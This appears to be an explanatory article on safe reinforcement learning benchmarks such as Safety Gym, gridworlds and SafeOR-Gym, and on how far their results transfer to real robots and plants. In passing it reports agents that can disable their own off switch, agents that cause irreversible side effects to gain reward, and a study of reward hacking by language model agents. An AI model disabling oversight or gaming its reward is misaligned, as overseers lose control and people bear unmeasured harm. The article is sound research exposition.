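# How well safe reinforcement learning benchmark results transfer to real deployments

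## What does a safe reinforcement learning benchmark test, and what would it mean for the result to transfer?

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records unsafe events, and a limit on how much cost the controller may accumulate. Engineers hope to use such controllers on robots, vehicles, power plants and patients, but researchers compare the training methods mostly in simulators, where collisions do no physical damage, on standard sets of tasks known as benchmark suites. Whether a good benchmark result is evidence about a real machine depends partly on the simulator and partly on what one expects to carry over, and people can mean quite different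 things when they say that a result "transfers".

### One task from Safety Gym

Much of the field works with Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, or its descendants. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes the suite's 18 environments with a safety constraint, one for every combination of three simulated robots, three tasks and two obstacle densities.

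The easiest to picture is PointGoal1. The robot, Point, is a small body on a flat plane with two controls, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Somewhere on the plane lies a green circle, the goal. Around it lie the hazards, which are also just circles on the ground. The robot can drive straight across them and nothing physical happens, but for every time step it spends inside one the simulator records a cost of 1. The reward comes from moving towards the goal and from reaching it, after which a new goal appears somewhere else and the hazards stay put. (The scene also contains one vase, a fragile object. At this level of difficulty the robot may hit it for free.)

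An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, which here lasts 1,000 time steps. After each episode, the simulator shuffles the layout, so memorising a route doesn't help. The agent learns a policy, which is a neural network that takes in the robot's sensor readings and outputs commands for the two controls. In the original experiments, Point trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes.

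The quickest way to a goal often runs through a hazard. Ray and colleagues trained agents with ordinary algorithms that ignored the cost, and these agents earned high rewards by going through hazards.

### The constraint, and how a Lagrangian method meets it

The standard way to write down the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

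Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J_r$ is its average total reward per episode, $J_c$ is its average total cost per episode, and $d$ is the cost limit, which a person has to choose. Ray and colleagues used 25 throughout, so a Point robot that spends 2.5 per cent of its time inside hazards counts as safe. Stricter definitions exist, such as a cap on the chance of a bad episode, but most of the benchmark results report the average.

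Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unsafe step is simple, but nobody knows the right penalty beforehand. If it is too small, the agent learns to drive through hazards anyway, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the suite, explains the alternative with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

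That is a Lagrangian method. In symbols it solves

$$\max_{\theta} \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi_\theta) - \lambda \, \big( J_c(\pi_\theta) - d \big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the neural network and $\lambda$ is the fine. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes (30 at a time for Point) and compares the average cost with the limit. If the cost is above 25, it raises $\lambda$. If the cost is below 25, it lowers $\lambda$, though never past zero. Then it nudges the network towards more reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and starts again. Suppose a shortcut gains 2 units of reward and takes 10 steps through a hazard. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 the shortcut is worth 2 − 1 = 1, and training reinforces it. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 it is worth 2 − 5 = −3, and training discourages it.

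The penalty $\lambda$ can lag behind the policy's behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the two can oscillate, with the policy breaking its constraint whenever $\lambda$ reacts too slowly. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) addresses this by replacing the simple update of $\lambda$ with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. Its tests are all in simulation, and it leaves tests on real robots to future work.

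The penalty also falls when a policy is comfortably under the limit, and this matters more for transfer. It falls until taking risks is worthwhile again, so training tends to finish with the cost not far below the limit. Gronauer (2022) found results consistent with this in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, a later suite that borrows tasks from Safety Gym. His Lagrangian method ended at between 70 and 100 per cent of the cost limit in 11 of 16 tasks, and above it in three. A policy that finishes just under the limit has little margin for any extra cost caused by errors in the simulator.

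### Why OpenAI built the suite, and what people use it for

A Lagrangian method learns to avoid hazards by driving into them. Ray and colleagues wrote that standard methods that keep no store of past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". These events are harmless in a simulator, but they built Safety Gym because they expected some agents to have to learn in the real world. They thought that good enough simulators would not exist for very complex systems, especially those that deal with people. OpenAI's example is a factory robot arm that flails at random at the start of its training, with workers nearby.

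This problem is called safe exploration, and it is why Ray and colleagues recommended recording the cost rate as well as the reward and cost of the finished policy. The cost rate is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. On a real robot, this is the measure that would include injuries during training. If a run's average training episode keeps to the cost limit of 25, its cost rate is at most 0.025.

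Robotics has mostly taken the opposite approach. According to *SLAC* (2025), most of the field's successes came from training a policy in a simulation that matches the world as closely as possible, then putting it on the robot "zero-shot", meaning with no further learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of real-world successes, found the same pattern in early work on four-legged walking robots, one of the areas where the technology is now mature enough for commercial products. The approach is attractive because any crashes during training happen in software.

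Gronauer changed the scoring to ignore violations during training and judge only the final policy, because a policy moved from simulator to robot needs to be safe at the start. This choice is reasonable and openly stated. Others kept the old rationale. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the direct successor to Safety Gym, repeated the 2019 forecast of a shift to real-world training in nearly the same words.

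The forecast may only have been premature. *SLAC* itself uses simulation only as preparation and then learns the task on the real robot, and *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on a real arm, using simple geometric rules to keep it safe. But the algorithms that the benchmarks made popular are poorly suited to learning on hardware. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that many CMDP algorithms ensure safety only once training has converged and may violate the constraint before then. So a suite intended to measure harm during learning is now used largely to compare finished policies.

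### Four things that "transfer" can mean

Whether a benchmark result transfers is a question of external validity, which Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, define as the generalisability of empirical findings to new environments, settings or populations. The classic formulation by the methodologists Campbell and Stanley, quoted in *Switching Contexts* (2021), also includes whether an effect holds when it is measured differently. This matters for safe reinforcement learning because a benchmark may count the steps an agent spends inside a painted circle, while the relevant measure in deployment may be damage to a machine.

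As *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues, following the theory of psychological testing, validity is a property of each inference made from a benchmark score, not of the benchmark itself. Each inference needs its own supporting assumptions, so the same results can be good evidence for one conclusion and no evidence for another. For safe reinforcement learning, four conclusions are worth separating.

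1. The score stays the same. A policy that earns a certain reward and cost in simulation earns about the same on the real system.
2. The constraint still holds. A policy within its cost limit in simulation stays within it on the real system.
3. The ranking stays the same. If algorithm A beats algorithm B in simulation, A also beats B on the real system.
4. Safe exploration carries over. A method that keeps to the limit throughout training in simulation also does so when it trains on hardware.

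Claims 1 and 2 are about a particular policy, and nobody can test them with Safety Gym because no physical Point robot exists to run the policy on. Ray and colleagues described their environments as "inspired by (though not exact simulations of)" real problems in robotics. A PointGoal1 result can therefore support at most claims 3 and 4, which are about algorithms. Testing claims 1 and 2 requires a simulator of a real device.

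If scores carried over exactly, claims 2 and 3 would follow. Scores never do, so one claim can hold while another fails. With a limit of 25, a policy whose cost rises from 5 in simulation to 20 in reality is still within the limit even though its cost has quadrupled, while a policy that goes from 24.9 to 25.3 exceeds the limit after hardly changing. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general bound, in which the real cost is at most the simulated cost plus a term that grows with the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how the simulator and the real system respond. Under this bound, passing in simulation guarantees passing in reality only if that term is no larger than the margin between the simulated cost and the limit.

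Claim 3 can hold while claim 2 fails. Take two algorithms and a cost limit of 25, with invented numbers:

| | Reward in simulation | Cost in simulation | Reward on the robot | Cost on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 20 | 18 | 15 | 32 |
| Algorithm B | 16 | 23 | 11 | 47 |

Suppose algorithm A earns more reward and does less harm than algorithm B, both in simulation and on a real robot, but the policies from both algorithms stay within the safety limit in simulation and exceed it on the robot. The benchmark ranked the algorithms correctly, so it helps a researcher decide which one to develop further. It would mislead an operator deciding whether to switch the robot on, because both policies passed the safety test in simulation.

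Rankings may transfer better than scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka review a case in which researchers rebuilt ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition, using the original method. Models did 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new pictures, but their order stayed the same.

The ImageNet evidence should be applied to safe reinforcement learning with caution. An image classifier's mistake has no effect on the next picture, while a robot that drifts off course then faces situations its training may never have covered. Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks also set a cost limit, whereas ImageNet has no pass mark. Under Gronauer's rule for comparing algorithms, which is typical, any policy within the limit beats any policy over it, and reward decides between policies that both pass. Suppose the limit is 25, and in simulation policy A has reward 20 and cost 24, while policy B has reward 16 and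 cost 15. A ranks higher. If both costs are 5 higher in reality, A exceeds the limit at 29 and B ranks higher with a cost of 20, even though the simulator's error was the same for both. This case is plausible because Lagrangian training tends to produce policies near the limit.

Even between simulators, only some findings transfer. Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm that Achiam and other colleagues published in 2017, did well against Lagrangian methods in its original tests. On Safety Gym the result was reversed. It missed the cost limit in virtually every environment, while the Lagrangian methods roughly kept to it, though Ray and colleagues left out one component of the original algorithm. On Gronauer's suite, with settings tuned for each task, it met the limit in 13 of 16 tasks, but the Lagrangian method still ranked first in 10. Safety Gym's ranking therefore mostly held on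 Gronauer's suite, but its finding that Constrained Policy Optimization misses the cost limit did not.

Unlike the other claims, claim 4 covers every policy used during training, including the poor early ones. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) writes it as a condition on each training episode $n$: $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$. A method can only promise this if it starts with some knowledge. The paper's method starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or from old data, and returns control to that policy whenever the predicted cost threatens to exceed the limit. The paper tests the method on Safety Gym tasks and then has it learn on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five seeds (training runs with different random starting points), it roughly doubled the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the limit throughout.

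Vignola and colleagues report a similar result on the same kind of car, over three seeds, with a method that requires a policy to be safe under every model in a set of plausible models of the car. Enforcing the constraint only on the average prediction led to higher costs on the car, and a version of this shortcut had already broken the constraint in their simulated tasks. This is about as direct as evidence for claim 4 gets, and it gives slight support to claim 3. But the evidence comes from one research group at ETH Zurich and one type of small car, and the guarantees behind both methods assume that someone can say in advance how wrong the starting model might be.

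## How closely do the benchmark suites resemble the systems they stand for?

Some suites resemble real systems more closely than Safety Gym does, but each models only part of the system. For example, a suite may model a small drone's dynamics without any obstacles, or a power station's operating rules without unexpected changes in demand.

### The main suites

The two oldest suites use grids. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents nine worlds of at most 10 by 10 cells, each about one safety problem, such as an agent that can disable its own off switch. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) worried that safety learned in such small, hand-made worlds might not generalise. They used a larger grid that runs Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells live, die and spread.

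Most of the others simulate machines. Safety-Gymnasium keeps Safety Gym's robots and adds a racing car, a four-legged "ant", speed limits, and a pair of robotic hands that throw and catch a ball. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds some of Safety-Gymnasium's tasks to run on graphics processors and adds new ones, including one in which a humanoid must crouch under a low ceiling. Tomilin's earlier suite, HASARD (2025), puts the agent inside a first-person shooter game, where it has to learn from camera images.

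*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) uses two classic problems from control engineering, a cart that balances a pole and a drone that moves only up and down or within a vertical plane. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) presents the Real-World RL suite, which adds the difficulties of real machines to simulated bodies that researchers already used as general tests. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) covers nine industrial planning problems, such as scheduling a chemical plant or stocking a supply chain, and includes no robots.

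| Suite | Agent | What it observes | What counts as a violation | Do test conditions differ from training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds | A piece on a small grid | The contents of the cells | Depends on the world: entering water, pushing a box into a corner | In one world the map changes; in several, a hidden score judges the agent |
| SafeLife | A piece on a 26 by 26 grid | The cells of the board | Disturbing patterns that have nothing to do with the task | Yes: fixed test levels, and a safety score that training does not use |
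| Safety-Gymnasium | Wheeled and legged robots, robotic hands | Sensor readings or camera images | Entering hazards, hitting objects, speeding, bending a joint too far | New layouts in the navigation tasks, same physics |
| safe-control-gym | Cart with pole, simplified drone | Positions, angles and speeds | Any step outside a bound on the machine's state or on the command | If the user chooses: altered masses, noise, outside forces |
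| Real-World RL suite | Cart with pole, walker, quadruped, humanoid | 5 to 78 numbers describing the body | Exceeding limits on joints, posture or contact force | Not by default: scores come from the end of training |
| SafeOR-Gym | Planner of a plant, grid or supply chain | Stocks, machine status, forecasts | Breaking an operating rule or capacity limit | Mostly not: the same fixed problem |
| CRAX | Simulated robots from Point to a humanoid | Body state and distance sensors, or images | Hazards, speed, height, forbidden foot contact, leaving the area | New placements, same physics |

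### New layouts, same physics

Safety Gym and its descendants reshuffle the layout in every episode, so their navigation tasks test robustness to new layouts, but not robustness in general.

Write $\ell$ for the layout and $\phi$ for the physical constants, such as mass, friction and motor strength. The simulator draws a new $\ell$ for each episode and keeps $\phi$ at one value, $\phi_0$. The benchmark therefore estimates

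$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\ell}\,[\,C(\pi, \ell, \phi_0)\,]$$

where $C$ is the cost of one episode. An operator needs the same average with the real machine's constants in place of $\phi_0$. Running another million layouts makes the estimate at $\phi_0$ more precise and adds no information about any other value.

In an invented example, a wheeled robot travels at 1 metre per second and has learned to brake 10 centimetres before a hazard. Its stopping distance is $v^2 / (2\mu g)$, where $v$ is the speed, $\mu$ the coefficient of friction between wheels and floor, and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. With $\mu$ at 0.8, the robot stops in about 6 centimetres and avoids the hazard. On a dusty floor with $\mu$ at 0.4, it needs about 13 centimetres and ends up inside the hazard, wherever the hazard is placed.

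Leike and colleagues designed one of their environments with this distinction in mind. The agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower. They deliberately trained the agent on a single map because, they argued, training on many variants would have made the test map just another example of the same kind, and the test would not have required very strong generalisation. By that standard, a new PointGoal1 layout is an easy test.

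The control suites do allow the physics to change. In safe-control-gym, users can randomise the drone's mass or the pole's length. Training this way, called domain randomisation, usually makes a policy more robust. But if the test masses come from the same range as the training masses, the lava argument applies again, this time to the range. The informative test uses masses outside that range, and the experimenter decides whether to run it.

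### What deployments have and most suites lack

Real systems respond with a delay. A sensor reading takes time to arrive, a safety check holds up a command, and a medical treatment may take months to show its effect. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that the usual simulator has no such delays. When they delayed observations or actions by up to 20 time steps, the performance of two strong algorithms fell as the delay grew. Delayed rewards mattered less, and outside the humanoid task performance dropped sharply only at a delay of about 100 steps. When they combined several difficulties, both algorithms failed quickly even at mild settings. These experiments measured reward and set no cost limit, so they don't show how much a delay increases the number of violations.

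Sensors also fail. The Real-World RL suite can make them stick or drop out, and safe-control-gym can add noise or a sudden jump to the readings. The Safety Gym family has no such faults by default. Wear is harder to imitate because the controller usually has no reading for the state of a bearing or the build-up in a pipe, and an aged pump just starts to respond differently. SafeOR-Gym has a maintenance task in which compressors break down if the agent services them too late, and one version adds random failures. But the agent can see exactly how long ago each compressor was last serviced.

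The benchmark suites include almost no people. Safety-Gymnasium has moving objects called "gremlins". The closest thing to a person who reacts is an opponent in one of the gridworlds, which uses the agent's past choices to guess which of two boxes it will open and puts the reward in the other. The off-switch gridworld represents a warehouse corridor where the switch is meant to keep the robot from colliding with workers, but Leike and colleagues left the workers out of the simulation. A policy can learn to avoid moving objects without ever encountering a pedestrian who steps aside, or one who doesn't because the robot has always stopped before.

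In the physical world, an accident often ends the run. In one gridworld, a robot that enters the water breaks and the episode ends. In PointGoal1, however, the robot drives through the hazard and collects its reward on the other side. SafeOR-Gym's plant-scheduling episodes also continue to their planned end regardless of what the agent has violated. Letting episodes continue is convenient for training because each one yields a full set of data. It also gives the agent experience of what to do after an accident, which it could not get with a wrecked machine.

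Real equipment usually has several limits at once, each with its own purpose. The Real-World RL suite tracks them separately. Its humanoid has limits on joint angles, joint speeds and posture, and on the forces on its head, torso and feet. SafeOR-Gym adds all the violations in a task into one cost, so a policy can offset more violations of one kind with fewer of another. A CMDP can have a separate limit for each constraint, so the designers chose to combine them.

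### A cost nobody has written down

All the methods in the previous section need someone to define the cost function, but in many workplaces nobody has done so. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that operators and product managers often take safety constraints for granted and never specify them. Old operating records are little help because violations in them are likely to be very rare.

Leike and colleagues reproduced this situation by giving each world two scores. The agent sees the reward $R$, but only the experimenter sees the performance score $R^*$, which includes the harm. In one world, a box blocks the direct path to the goal. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that pushing the box straight down into a corner, where the agent can never move it out again, earns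 a reward of 45 but a hidden score of only 35. Taking a detour and pushing the box sideways earns 43 on both scores. An agent that sees only the reward will therefore push the box into the corner to earn two more points.

A Lagrangian method would do the same, because the cost it receives here is always zero.

In SafeLife, a larger version of the problem, the agent earns points for building some patterns and removing others, but damage to fragile green patterns nearby doesn't affect its reward. To measure damage, Wainwright and Eckersley simulate what the board would have looked like if the agent had done nothing. They sample 1,000 later states of that board and 1,000 of the board the agent left behind. The safety score is roughly how much green pattern would have to move, and how far, to turn one set of states into the other. They insist that nobody should train an agent on this score. Penalising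 damage to green cells would be trivial, they write, but in practice there are more possible side effects than anyone can list.

So these two suites look the least realistic, but they contain a feature of real deployments that the robot suites leave out. Their weakness is that the experimenter still had to decide what counts as harm. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that each hidden score is specific to its own world and may not carry over to other cases of the same problem.

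### What an industrial constraint looks like

The plant rules in SafeOR-Gym's unit commitment task are very different from a rule about a circle on the floor. In the version that Ramanujam and colleagues tested, the agent runs five generators for 24 hours. Every hour, it uses a demand forecast to decide which generators should be on and how much power each should produce.

Whether Point is in a hazard depends only on where it is now. Whether the agent may switch off a generator depends on when it switched it on, because frequent starts and stops wear the machine out. The agent's observations therefore include each generator's recent on-off history. There is also a limit on how fast output can rise:

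$$p_{t+1} - p_t \;\le\; RU \cdot u_t + SU \cdot v_{t+1}$$

Here $p_t$ is the output in hour $t$, $u_t$ is 1 if the generator is already running, and $v_{t+1}$ is 1 if it is just starting. $RU$ and $SU$ are the largest increases allowed in those two cases.

Suppose a generator is running at 60 megawatts with an $RU$ of 20 (again invented numbers). If the agent orders 110 megawatts, the simulator sets the output to 80 and adds a cost of 30 times a penalty factor. If the agent tries to switch off a generator that has to stay on for two more hours, the simulator leaves it on and applies a fixed penalty. The simulator never carries out the forbidden action, so the cost counts attempts, and the rest of the day continues from a legal state. How well this matches a real power station depends on whether the station has a similar layer that corrects bad commands. Without one, the first illegal order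 might damage the generator or trip it offline, and the agent would face a situation it had never seen in training.

The total cost is the sum of these penalties, so it mixes a count of bad switching orders with excess megawatts. Ramanujam and colleagues then judge the total against a limit of 25, which Ray and colleagues used for time spent in hazards and which has no particular meaning for a generator.

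In this task, the simulator treats unmet demand (a power cut, for customers) like fuel, subtracting it from the reward at a set price and leaving it out of the safety cost. The same suite's task about building new power stations includes unmet demand in the safety cost. Both choices are defensible, but an agent could pass the first task's safety test while leaving part of the city without power.

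The suite represents rules realistically but uncertainty much less so. Most of its problems are deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same results. Ramanujam and colleagues chose deterministic problems because existing algorithms already struggled with them, and they list uncertainty and interacting agents as future work.

### What the designers and a literature mapping say about the limits

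The benchmark designers are mostly frank about the limits of their suites. Ji and colleagues write that the transferability of Safety-Gymnasium results to complex, safety-critical applications "may be limited". They have not fully included human-related constraints, which they consider paramount where humans and machines work together, and they leave transfer to physical robots to future work. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that eventual tests on real robots are important, and say they chose simulation to lower the barrier to entry. Tomilin and colleagues mention that their physics engine cannot yet handle some types of collision, and that they evaluate only average cost.

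Dulac-Arnold and colleagues are more optimistic. They believe that an algorithm that can handle the combined difficulties on their list would be a good candidate for many real systems. This is plausible because they drew the list from experience with real applications, but all their experiments are in simulation.

The wider literature has relied heavily on simple tasks. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning published between January 2017 and August 2022. Of the 168 experiments in these papers, 42 took place in grid worlds and 62 were robot control tasks, many of them in standard simulators. Only 14 of the papers tested a method in more than one application area.

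They also catalogued 178 risks in these experiments. For 67 of them, the worst outcome had no real-world counterpart because the task was abstract. The main victim was the agent itself in 148 cases and another actor, such as a person or another robot, in only 10. They could not assign a frequency to 35 of the risks, but each of the others occurred at least 1 per cent of the time in the situations where it could occur. Many serious accidents are rarer than that. An agent that is penalised every time it enters a hazard gets thousands of examples to learn from, while one that faces a one-in-ten-thousand chance of collision may finish training without experiencing any.

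The severity ratings involve judgement, and the mapping does not cover Safety-Gymnasium, SafeOR-Gym or CRAX, which appeared later. These newer suites add industrial rules, cameras and faster simulation, but do little to represent people or rare events.

### The case for toy tasks

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues urge researchers to look for harder problems, but they also value shared benchmarks for making studies easier to compare. There are good reasons to keep the tasks simple.

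When a policy fails on a real robot, the cause could be the algorithm, a loose cable, a late signal or a badly chosen cost function. A small simulated task removes most of these possible causes. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues could tell that delayed actions do more harm than delayed rewards only because they changed one thing at a time. Simple tasks can also have a known best reward, a figure no one has for a delivery robot in a crowded street. For SafeOR-Gym's deterministic problems, an ordinary optimisation program can compute the highest reward that satisfies every constraint, so researchers know how far an algorithm falls short.

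Researchers can also repeat simulated experiments quickly and without hurting anyone. Tomilin and colleagues ran their full set of experiments, hundreds of training runs, in two weeks on a single graphics processor, and estimate that Safety-Gymnasium would have needed close to a year. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk, using 30,000 episodes per run and five runs for each algorithm. Training physical humanoids this way would soon break them.

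Small tasks can also be adapted to test newer technology than they were made for. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models on text versions of the 2017 gridworlds, with prompts that leave out the goals and dangers so that the models have to explore.

Leike and colleagues make the more ambitious argument that their gridworlds can serve as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a tiny grid is unlikely to behave safely in a complex setting where testing is much harder. By this reasoning, failing the check is stronger evidence than passing it, and the grid need not closely resemble the real system.

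The argument works best when the grid and the deployment give the agent the same information. An algorithm that walks into the water even though it always knows its distance from the water will probably have the same problem elsewhere. An algorithm that ruins the box had no way of knowing that the box mattered, and Leike and colleagues concede that such tests can seem unfair. That failure may be irrelevant in a plant where engineers have written down every relevant limit, but it is a serious warning for a home or a hospital ward, where much of what matters is unwritten.

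## Does a passing safety score mean that a policy is safe?

Even if the cost function correctly records every hazard, the usual test only checks whether a policy's average cost per episode is within a limit, so policies with very different patterns of risk can pass. In a hypothetical example, policy A incurs a cost of 20 in every episode. Policy B incurs none in 98 per cent of episodes and 1,000 in the other 2 per cent, which it spends entirely inside hazards. Both average 20, so both pass at a limit of 25.

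Which one is safer depends on what the hazard stands for. If it is a stairwell, A falls down it on every run and B on one run in fifty. If it is a hot floor that damages the robot only after 100 steps in a row, A is never damaged and B still burns out on one run in fifty. The common safety measures split in the same way (assuming that A's unsafe steps never come two in a row):

| | Policy A | Policy B |
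|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 20 | 20 |
| Episodes with no violation | 0% | 98% |
| Episodes that cost more than 25 | 0% | 2% |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes | 20 | 200 |
| Longest unbroken run of unsafe steps | 1 | 1,000 |

### What an average below 25 rules out

The standard measure is the expected cumulative cost, $J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[C]$, where $C = \sum_t c_t$ is the total cost over one episode and $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$. The limit of 25 comes from Ray and colleagues' own experiments, not from Safety Gym itself, and later work kept it.

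A Lagrangian method would also treat A and B identically during training because it adjusts its penalty using only the gap between average cost and the limit, as Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. *SteinGate* (2026) objects more generally that, under an average limit, many safe runs can balance out a rare catastrophe.

An average does say something about how often violations happen, but not much. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the upper bound. The chance that at least one step is unsafe is at most the sum of the chances for each step, and that sum is the expected number of unsafe steps:

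$$\mathbb{P}(C > 0) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[C]$$

With a limit of 25, this guarantees only that the probability of a violation is at most 25, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 1. The limit would have to be 0.01 to guarantee violations in at most 1 per cent of episodes.

An episode of 1,000 steps can have a total cost of at most 1,000, so an average cost of 20 requires violations in at least 2 per cent of episodes. A score of 20 is therefore compatible with any violation rate from 2 per cent (policy B) to 100 per cent (policy A).

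### Limiting the chance of a violation

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad episode directly. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, write it as

$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge k) \le \beta$$

where $k$ is the cost that makes an episode bad and $\beta$ is the share of bad episodes the designer will accept. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter form in which the robot must stay inside a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. They note that a suitable cost function can make an average limit imply this condition, but that the two are not equivalent.

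Chance constraints don't measure how far an episode goes past the limit $k$, so another 900 unsafe steps beyond it make no difference. Chow and colleagues recommend a different measure where rare losses can be large.

They are also harder to train with. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) explains that whether a policy qualifies depends on the probability of a tail event, and a batch of training episodes may contain few or no such events. Mestres and colleagues derive how many episodes their method needs for its safety guarantee. Under their formula, keeping the error in the estimated violation probability to one percentage point takes tens of thousands of episodes per policy update. They acknowledge that the version they trained for a humanoid robot and a small drone does not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

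### SB-TRPO: within the usual limit, with violations in a third of episodes

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive cost limit is the wrong target wherever a single violation is catastrophic. They score policies with two further measures. For $N$ episodes with rewards $R_i$ and costs $C_i$,

$$\text{safety probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C_i = 0], \qquad \text{safe reward} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \,\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0]$$

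where $\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0]$ is 1 for an episode without violations and 0 otherwise. Safety probability is the share of clean episodes. Safe reward is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

At each update, their training method calculates the largest cost reduction that a small change to the policy could achieve. It requires only a fixed fraction of that reduction (three quarters in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. They compared it with ten existing methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using the hardest version, level 2, for the navigation tasks. Each run lasted 20 million training steps, with five seeds per method. They set the cost limit of the ten existing methods to zero, so all 11 methods were trained with the goal of no violations.

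Four of the methods had the following results on Point Goal, a harder version of PointGoal1 with more hazards and with vases the robot must not hit. FOCOPS is related to Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) but is computationally simpler.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Safety probability | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 1.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | 1.3 |
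| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% | 2.2 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | −1.3 |

SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 would comfortably pass the usual limit of 25, yet 32 per cent of its episodes include a violation. Those episodes average about 56 unsafe steps each (18 divided by 0.32). CPO has half the average cost but still violates the constraint in one episode in seven. It also fails at the task, since a negative reward on Point Goal means the robot tends to move away from the goal.

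None of the 11 methods got above 88 per cent on Point Goal. They did much better on the easier tasks, and several had practically no violations on one that limits a hopping robot's speed. So the gap between passing on average and having clean episodes depends heavily on the task.

These figures come from the last 50 episodes of training, when the policy still chose its actions partly at random. The randomness is usually removed for deployment, which could raise or lower the violation rate.

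The two new scores have their own problems. One step over the edge of a hazard lowers safety probability as much as a whole episode inside it. A reckless policy can get a high safe reward by earning enough in its few episodes without violations, which is why FOCOPS has the highest safe reward in the table despite violations in two thirds of its episodes. When rewards are negative, a violation improves safe reward by replacing a negative number with zero, so CPO's safe reward is higher than its ordinary reward.

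### How bad the worst episodes are

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst episodes. For the worst 10 per cent,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C) = \frac{1}{0.1}\int_{0.9}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\, du$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of episodes do not exceed. With 100 test episodes, it is simply the average of the ten most expensive.

Tetteh and Fleming tested trained policies on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, running each one for 100 episodes with no random variation in its actions. A policy passes the ordinary test if its average cost is within the limit of 25. They call it tail-safe if its CVaR, the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes, is also within that limit. On PointGoal1, CPO passed the ordinary test with an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Three other methods failed both tests, with average costs of 47 to 52.

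The clearest case is PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal. The policy trained with the paper's own method had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204. Since costs are never negative, the worst tenth of episodes can average at most ten times the overall mean, and they reach that limit only if all the other episodes have zero cost. These two figures are at that limit, allowing for rounding, so nearly all the harm came from one episode in ten. That is much closer to policy B than to policy A. The policy also earned almost no reward, so it passed the safety test without doing the task.

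Locomotion tasks, where the cost is for exceeding a speed limit, looked different. On the four-legged Ant, a Lagrangian method had a low cost both on average (2.9) and in its worst episodes (a CVaR of 6.1).

Tetteh and Fleming tested whether training against the tail of the cost distribution, instead of the average, could fix the navigation policies. They tried four families of stricter constraint, including one that gives the policy its remaining cost budget and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is gone. On PointGoal1, all four failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, reward fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130.

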